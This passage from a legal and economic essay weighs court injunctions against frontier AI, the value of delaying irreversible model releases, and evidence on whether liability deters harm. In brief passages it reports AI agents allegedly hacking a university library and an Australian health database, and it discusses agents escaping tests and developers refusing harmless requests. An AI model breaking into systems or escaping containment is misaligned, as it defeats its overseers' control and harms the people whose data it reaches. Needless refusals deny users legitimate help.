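Johnson replaced two of the guesses with equally plausible ones, raising the benefits to $3 billion and cutting the loss to $180 trillion. The project then had a net benefit of about $1.1 billion.

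Expert witnesses would not settle the matter either, because almost every particle physicist had a career at stake. Johnson would therefore have the judge examine how the experts reached their conclusion, looking at four possible sources of error:

- **New theory.** Physicists had already abandoned two arguments for the collider's safety, one from 1999 and one from 2003, as theory changed.
- **Mistakes in the work.** In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had left a reaction out of their model.
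- **Group pressure.** Scientists may keep quiet about doubts that their colleagues would ridicule.
- **Self-interest.** Every author of the two main safety papers on black holes had ties to CERN.

These sources of error matter because a very low estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Johnson cites a formula by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg:

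P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

The weakness is that the 1 in 10,000 figure is invented and determines almost the whole answer. Proof that experts were biased gives a judge a reason to distrust their reassurance, but it isn't evidence that the experiment is dangerous. Johnson thought the odds of doomsday "quite slim" and took no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider. The proposal also relies on a version of the injunction test that requires only "serious questions" and lopsided hardships. A federal judge who followed *Winter* would have to find the disaster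 likely. Johnson's method is therefore better at showing when a court should hear the evidence than when it should grant an injunction.

### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

Economists have a different argument for caution, which does not require a disaster to be likely. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Because development cannot be undone, preserving the area for now lets a decision-maker learn more before choosing whether to develop it. That chance to learn is valuable even to someone who is indifferent to risk.

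Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Publication brings society $1 billion of benefits in the first year and $2 billion afterwards. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that criminals will learn to use after the first year, causing $20 billion of harm. The expected gain from publishing now is

$1 billion + $2 billion − (10% × $20 billion) = $1 billion

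This is positive, so publishing looks worthwhile. But suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. If the developer waits, it loses the first year's benefits and publishes only if the model turns out to be safe:

90% × $2 billion = $1.8 billion

Waiting is worth $800 million more than publishing. It is the better choice if the chance of danger is above about 5.6%, although publishing has a positive expected value until that chance reaches 15%.

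The advantage exists because the release would be irreversible. If the developer instead offered the model through its own service, it could collect the first year's benefits, finish the tests and withdraw the model if necessary. In this example that would be worth $2.8 billion, more than either alternative.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if people learn enough about the model in the meantime. If the tests caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth $900 million, slightly less than publishing at once. A court that ordered a pause without any testing might therefore do more harm than good.

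Sunstein's irreversible harm principle, under which regulators pay to keep their options open, rests on the same reasoning. How much they should pay depends on what they could lose and how much they expect to learn.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Delay can also do irreversible harm, as Sunstein points out. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year. A one-year pause would cost those lives, so it would save more than it cost only if it removed a risk of human extinction greater than

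10,000 / 8 billion = 1 in 800,000

A judge would have to decide whether the risk was high enough to justify a pause. If harm to future generations counts, a much lower risk would justify one.

But the harm from a pause is often easier to limit. A developer can save a partly trained model and resume training later, though it may never regain its lead over rivals. A judge can also shorten the pause or exempt medical uses.

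Another objection is that this reasoning would block almost any new technology, because someone can imagine a catastrophe from it. Sunstein himself criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle because they forbid both action and inaction. The German court's requirement of a coherent causal account is a reasonable filter, since it would exclude a vague fear of superintelligence but not test results showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

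Courts can also fit the remedy to the risk. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping mine waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby cities. A federal appeals court thought the danger to health was serious enough to require a remedy but too uncertain to justify closing the plant at once, so it gave the company a reasonable time to switch to disposing of its waste on land.

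Judges' lack of expertise is harder to overcome. They can appoint their own experts, but in a small field those experts may depend on the companies, much as the physicists depended on CERN. Judges are better equipped to order a developer to complete a test than to predict what an untested model will do.

### Asking a court to stop an AI model

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable models, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such models on their own (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). As of the next day, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

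Suing in state court helps the nonprofits, because *Winter* and *Clapper* do not bind California judges deciding state-law claims. To show the loss that the Unfair Competition Law requires, the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work, as reported in ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). LASST, one of whose lawyers also represents them, made much the same argument over the Hugging Face breach. The argument would probably fail in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot gain standing just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

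Hugging Face's past injury alone is not enough for a federal injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man during a traffic stop, but he could not get an order against chokeholds because he could not show that police were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's agents were likely to attack it again.

California's attorney general is in the best position to sue. The state doesn't need to have been injured itself, and it can demand documents before filing a case. California judges also consider both the chance of success and the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending, and strength on one can make up for weakness on the other. If a public body will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

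The state also avoids the cost of a bond. Private claimants who win a temporary injunction normally have to post one to cover the defendant's losses in case the order proves wrong. If a model would earn $500 million a month, a six-month halt could require a $3 billion bond. Judges can set a much lower amount for groups acting in the public interest, but a developer would fight hard against a reduction.

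#### The evidence and how to get it

Claimants would need to show how a particular model could cause the harm, how likely that is, and what a pause would achieve. Test results and incident logs are the best evidence. Some of this evidence appears in the safety plans and model reports that California requires, and employees may disclose more. For the rest, private claimants depend on court-ordered disclosure, which usually takes months. A judge can speed this up, but a developer can announce a model and publish its weights on the same day, so people outside the company may not learn of the release in time to ask a court to stop it.

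AI claimants have one advantage that Wagner and Sancho lacked, because AI executives have described the danger themselves, while CERN denied there was any. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. But Amodei's estimate covers the whole future of AI, so a court could learn little from it about how much danger the next model adds.

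#### Training, services and published weights

The case for a court order depends on what the developer is about to do. Training a model does not usually hurt anyone directly, so claimants would have to show that the model might escape during tests or that its release is close. Offering the model as a service is easier to reverse, because the developer can switch it off. That weakens the case for stopping it in advance, although a single misuse could still kill people. Publishing the weights is the clearest irreversible step, but the harm usually depends on what some unknown person does later. The developer may also argue that the weights are speech, which courts very rarely block before publication.

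In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), an American judge granted the government a temporary injunction against a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour might contribute to nuclear war. But the government relied on a statute that restricted nuclear secrets, and it dropped the case six months later after a newspaper published similar information. An order against one AI developer could fail in the same way if another published an equally capable model. The nonprofits have reduced this problem by suing five companies together, but a California court has little power over developers abroad.

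A request to halt frontier AI is most likely to fail because it is hard to prove that a particular model is likely to cause a catastrophe. The nonprofits have much better evidence of smaller harms. They allege that AI agents tried to hack a university library and got into an Australian government health database, and that companies are investigating thousands of similar events. A judge could find that more break-ins are likely, but an injunction has to fit the harm that the claimant proves. These facts would more readily support an order to test agents without internet access than a freeze on development. Such an order would also make a far more damaging escape less likely, but it would not stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

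## Whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies safer

Courts rarely stop a dangerous project in advance, so liability prevents harm mainly by making companies expect to pay for it. Anyone who relies on liability assumes that this expectation changes what companies do. Economists test this assumption by checking whether accidents became rarer or more common where a new law made lawsuits easier or harder. Most of the evidence concerns drivers and doctors, whose accidents are frequent and well recorded. In a 2015 review on the legal website Jotwell, Nora Freeman Engstrom called the results of forty years of research "maddeningly inconclusive".

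### Drivers who are harder to sue

By 1975, sixteen US states had adopted no-fault car insurance. Under this system, injured people claim from their own insurer, regardless of who caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if their losses or injuries are serious enough. If the fear of lawsuits makes drivers careful, no-fault laws should lead to more deaths.

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) tested whether no-fault laws, which limit lawsuits over car accidents, increase traffic deaths. They used data from every state and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier researchers had not separated the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that only required insurance. They found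 that the limits on lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%, equivalent to between 2,400 and 3,200 lives a year nationwide. Deaths also rose more where the law made suing harder. But when they used only data from a four-year window around each law, a much smaller sample, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

They also estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raises deaths by about 2%, because people who buy insurance only when the law requires it have less to lose from a crash once insured. This estimate is less reliable, since the compulsory insurance laws themselves had no clear effect on deaths.

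Other studies of no-fault reach conflicting results. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) found higher fatal accident rates under no-fault between 1982 and 1994. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no such increase. In the 1980s, one team reversed an earlier finding of more deaths by running the same regressions on more years of data.

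On balance, this research gives some support to deterrence. Drivers are also a hard test of it, because they could die in a crash and so already have a strong reason to be careful. Managers are seldom in physical danger from their company's products, so the prospect of a lawsuit could matter more to them.

### Two decades of limits on American lawsuits

Since the 1980s, many American states have limited what injured people can recover in lawsuits. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) compared states' rates of accidental death, excluding motor vehicle deaths, from 1981 to 2000. Four kinds of limit were associated with about 42,900 fewer deaths and two others with about 18,600 more, a net reduction of roughly 24,000.

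This is the opposite of what simple deterrence predicts. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that companies pass the cost of lawsuits on to customers, who then buy fewer medicines and less safety equipment. Doctors may also move to states where malpractice insurance is cheaper, and people who expect less compensation may take more care of themselves. Rubin and Shepherd could not tell which explanation was right.

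Its main result is also fragile. States that limited lawsuits may already have been getting safer for other reasons. When Rubin and Shepherd checked for this by letting each state's death rate follow its own trend, most of the effects shrank or disappeared.

| Limit on lawsuits | Change in deaths, main estimate | Change in deaths, with state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% |
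| Stronger evidence needed for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest owed before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Deducting the victim's insurance payments from the award | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Letting the jury hear about those payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

Limits on product liability accounted for the most lives apparently saved, about 16,800, but had almost no effect once the state trends were included. The only clearly statistically significant effect in the last column is that deaths rose when injurers could deduct the victim's own insurance payments from what they owed, which supports deterrence. The fall in deaths after caps on pain-and-suffering damages is borderline.

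The outcome is also an imprecise measure of companies' conduct. Falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of the deaths, and many of these probably involved no company that anyone could sue.

*Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) found the opposite overall result for road deaths. It linked the reforms of 1980 to 2000 with about 7,500 additional deaths, though some individual reforms were associated with fewer. Researchers also disagree about joint liability. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that accidental deaths fell after states restricted it, perhaps because careless people could no longer leave a richer defendant to pay the damages, but the 2007 study found no significant change after the same reform. State death rates therefore cannot settle whether liability makes companies more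 careful.

### Doctors who cannot be sued

The military provides a cleaner comparison. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber examined the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. At the time, active-duty service members could not sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Family members treated there could sue, and so could service members sent to civilian hospitals. Several base hospitals closed during those years, and many service members had to move to doctors they could sue.

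Military patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Their death and readmission rates were no worse. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to practice defensive medicine, ordering tests that did patients little good. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive" in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may not earn more by ordering more tests.

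An AI developer could respond to liability in a similar way, by refusing harmless requests or running tests that look good in court but find few dangers.

Reviews of the wider research also find that the threat of lawsuits brings little benefit to patients. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, examined 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of a lawsuit and the quality of care. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce treatment without generally making patients worse off. They caution that a study with imprecise data can miss a real effect. A hospital association, whose members benefit from such caps, paid for their research.

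*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the 2020 review, argues that combining subtle legal changes with other measures of risk may have hidden real effects. It adds that doctors tend to know little about the law and respond little to actual differences in their legal risk. AI companies employ lawyers to follow such differences, so they may respond more.

The best evidence that the threat of lawsuits does improve safety comes from Zabinski and Black (2022), who found in *The deterrent effect of tort law* that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped damages. An earlier version of the study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, and found an increase of 10% to 15%. The rise was gradual and mostly involved nonfatal mistakes, which could explain why studies of death rates had missed it. Zabinski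 and Black relied on billing records, though, and accept that some other change in those states could have caused the increase.

Doctors have weak financial incentives to respond to the threat of lawsuits. Engstrom reports that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, that insurance usually pays, and that a doctor's premium rarely depends on past claims. A large AI developer would bear much more of its own losses, so a weak effect on doctors does not rule out a strong effect on developers.

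What a legal rule requires may matter more than the size of the damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no sign that it got worse after states capped damages. If AI developers respond the same way, a ruling that specified what careful containment requires could improve safety more than a larger award. But medicine already had better practices for courts to require, and a court has no such standard to adopt where nobody knows how to make an AI model safe.

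### Innovation under the threat of lawsuits

Weil expects strict liability to make developers look for new safety methods, but lawsuits could also discourage innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, compared large American manufacturers. Liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15% at the average level of liability costs, but lowered it at very high levels. The study supports moderate liability, but it measured spending on all kinds of research, and companies that spent more did not necessarily make safer products.

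Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that the threat of lawsuits had a harmful effect on medical implants. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, and many of them broke apart in patients' bodies. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more on its defence than it had earned from the sales. Several suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

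In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices. Congress limited the liability of suppliers of implant materials in 1998.

A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position to DuPont. If hospitals account for 1% of its revenue but most of its legal risk, it may refuse to serve them, even if its model would save lives there. The study does not show that patients were worse off overall, because patent counts do not measure whether the implants that were never developed would have been safe.

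### Whether companies stop looking for danger

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents when the other asks for them, a process called discovery. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives companies an incentive to avoid testing. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but a company that never ran a test has no results to hand over.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a claimant without internal documents would win half the time. The developer expects to pay $1 million. Now suppose testing reveals a flaw, and fixing it halves the chance of harm. If the test records raise the claimant's chance of winning to 90%, and punitive damages double the award, the developer expects to pay

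1% × 90% × $200 million = $1.8 million

The developer is worse off even though the model is safer. If the jury instead treats the records as proof of care, so that the claimant wins only 20% of the time and receives no punitive damages, the expected payment falls to $200,000. Kierans and colleagues expect this better result, citing research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry that found thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get.

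Federal evidence law gives more protection to safety repairs than to investigations. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. Without this rule, companies might hesitate to fix a danger. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule does not cover reports on what went wrong, so a developer that adds a safeguard after an accident may still have to hand over the analysis behind it.

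California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants in strict liability cases to use later improvements as evidence. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits to keep evidence out of one case.

General Motors' 2014 recall of 2.6 million cars shows that legal discovery can both discourage employees from recording safety problems and help expose those problems. A faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, and GM's compensation fund linked it to 124 deaths. An inquiry commissioned by GM found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any, although it found no written instruction against taking notes. But a lawsuit also helped expose the defect, when an expert working for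 the family of a woman who died in 2010 found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, provides broader evidence from interviews with more than sixty people who deal with data breaches. Lawyers often run the investigation of a breach so that its findings stay confidential. Some tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all. The company then learns less about how to prevent another breach. Interviews cannot establish how many later breaches this causes, but investigating a data breach is similar to investigating an AI agent's escape from a test.

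In medicine, admitting mistakes has not led to the increase in liability that many people feared. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting mistakes and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits, according to Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010). The study had no comparison hospitals, and claims were falling across Michigan anyway. But a later Massachusetts study with comparison hospitals also found that disclosure did not increase liability. Fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason doctors hide mistakes. A 2006 survey of more than 2,600 doctors found similar attitudes to disclosure in the United States and Canada, although Canadian doctors are sued much less often.

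In aviation, people report far more when they are protected. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The system has received about two million reports. However, it protects people from the regulator's penalties, so it does not show how they would respond to protection from lawsuits.

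The evidence shows that fear of lawsuits affects what companies write down and share. Nobody has measured how often it stops them from looking for dangers at all, which matters most for frontier AI.

### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

The most direct evidence about AI companies comes from the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Within a day of Megan Garcia's suit in October 2024, Character.AI announced new protections, including a message directing users to a suicide prevention line and changes to its models for minors. After families in Texas sued that December, the company described a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.

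OpenAI responded just as fast to the Raine family's complaint, which Ramakrishnan dates to August 26, 2025. That day, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken during long conversations and said it would introduce parental controls, which it launched about five weeks later.

These dates suggest that the suits at least affected when the companies acted. But Character.AI could not have designed and built all of its changes in a day, and OpenAI had said three weeks before the Raine complaint that it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distressed users.

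Character.AI took its most expensive step in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. By then more families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. This omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits played no part, because admitting that they had forced the change could have hurt the company's defence.

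Meta is a rough comparison for OpenAI and Character.AI, which made changes after lawsuits. In August 2025, Reuters published internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage, and within weeks it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers. Publicity and pressure from senators were enough to produce changes similar to those at the other two companies.

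Publicity can influence engineering as well as policy. In another study, Galasso and Luo found that makers of medical scanners patented more ways to reduce radiation after news reports in 2009 that hospitals had given patients excessive doses.

The effects of lawsuits are hard to separate from those of publicity, because a complaint often creates the publicity. Garcia's and the Raines' lawyers, for example, quoted chat transcripts that journalists would otherwise have struggled to obtain. Litigation probably sped up changes that the companies had other reasons to make. There is no good evidence yet on how many deaths those changes prevented.

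### From ordinary accidents to rare disasters

Customers and journalists could see the harm in these cases, and each company could expect more lawsuits if it did nothing. Trout points out that market pressure does much less to protect strangers whom an escaped AI agent might hurt. The speed of the chatbot companies' response is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

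In another respect, the older studies may understate how much liability could protect strangers. Some of its drawbacks arise because victims are customers, who pay for lawsuits through higher prices or rely on compensation instead of taking care. For example, Congress exempted makers of small aircraft from most liability once a plane is 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. People who depend on a power grid cannot protect themselves this way against someone else's AI agent, so shielding its developer from liability would be unlikely to bring the same benefit.

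Fukushima is one of the few cases that test liability against an extreme risk. The plant's operator, Tepco, faced unlimited liability, even without proof of fault. In 2008 its own analysis suggested that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for more study and put off building defences. A tsunami of roughly that height struck in 2011. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japanese nuclear governance before the disaster. Unlimited liability did not get Tepco to build the defences in time, though one case cannot show how it would have behaved with less liability.

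An AI company's managers could wrongly judge a disaster too unlikely to plan for. Drivers, doctors and their insurers learn from frequent accidents, but these managers may never see an accident that would correct their estimate.

Statistics on disasters themselves won't settle the question either. Suppose six developers each run an agent like the one in the grid example for ten years. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of blackouts is

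6 × 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.06

If liability persuaded all six companies to take the precaution, the expected number of blackouts would fall to 0.03. Researchers would almost certainly see no blackouts in either case. In the Texas oil study, researchers could detect the effect of compulsory bonds because the study covered thousands of companies and many small accidents.

### Measuring the effect on AI developers

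Researchers could count smaller failures instead. If the number of times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing fell from 80 to 40, the change would be large enough to notice. But the drop would suggest a lower risk of catastrophe only if the precautions that caused it also prevented the most dangerous escapes.

A falling count could also mean that a company was looking less carefully. If a company has 100 failures a year and detects half of them, it records 50. If it records 30 the next year, it may have had 60 failures and again detected half, or had 100 and detected only 30%. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how many tests the company ran, how closely it monitored them, and how often its lawyers restricted what staff could write. Outside experts could also plant known faults in the company's test environment and measure what share its staff found.

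Researchers could separate the effect of lawsuits from that of publicity by comparing dangers that attract similar attention but carry different legal risks. For example, courts are much more likely to award damages when an AI agent injures people than when it causes businesses purely financial losses. A developer that responds to liability should therefore work harder to prevent the injuries, even when the financial losses are just as large and embarrassing. The EU's new product liability rules create a similar contrast, because they cover damage to private property but not to property used only for business.

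From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents that developers report to it. The summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so researchers will not be able to use it to compare a developer's record before and after a lawsuit. The state could allow that comparison by giving independent researchers confidential access to each company's reports and testing records.
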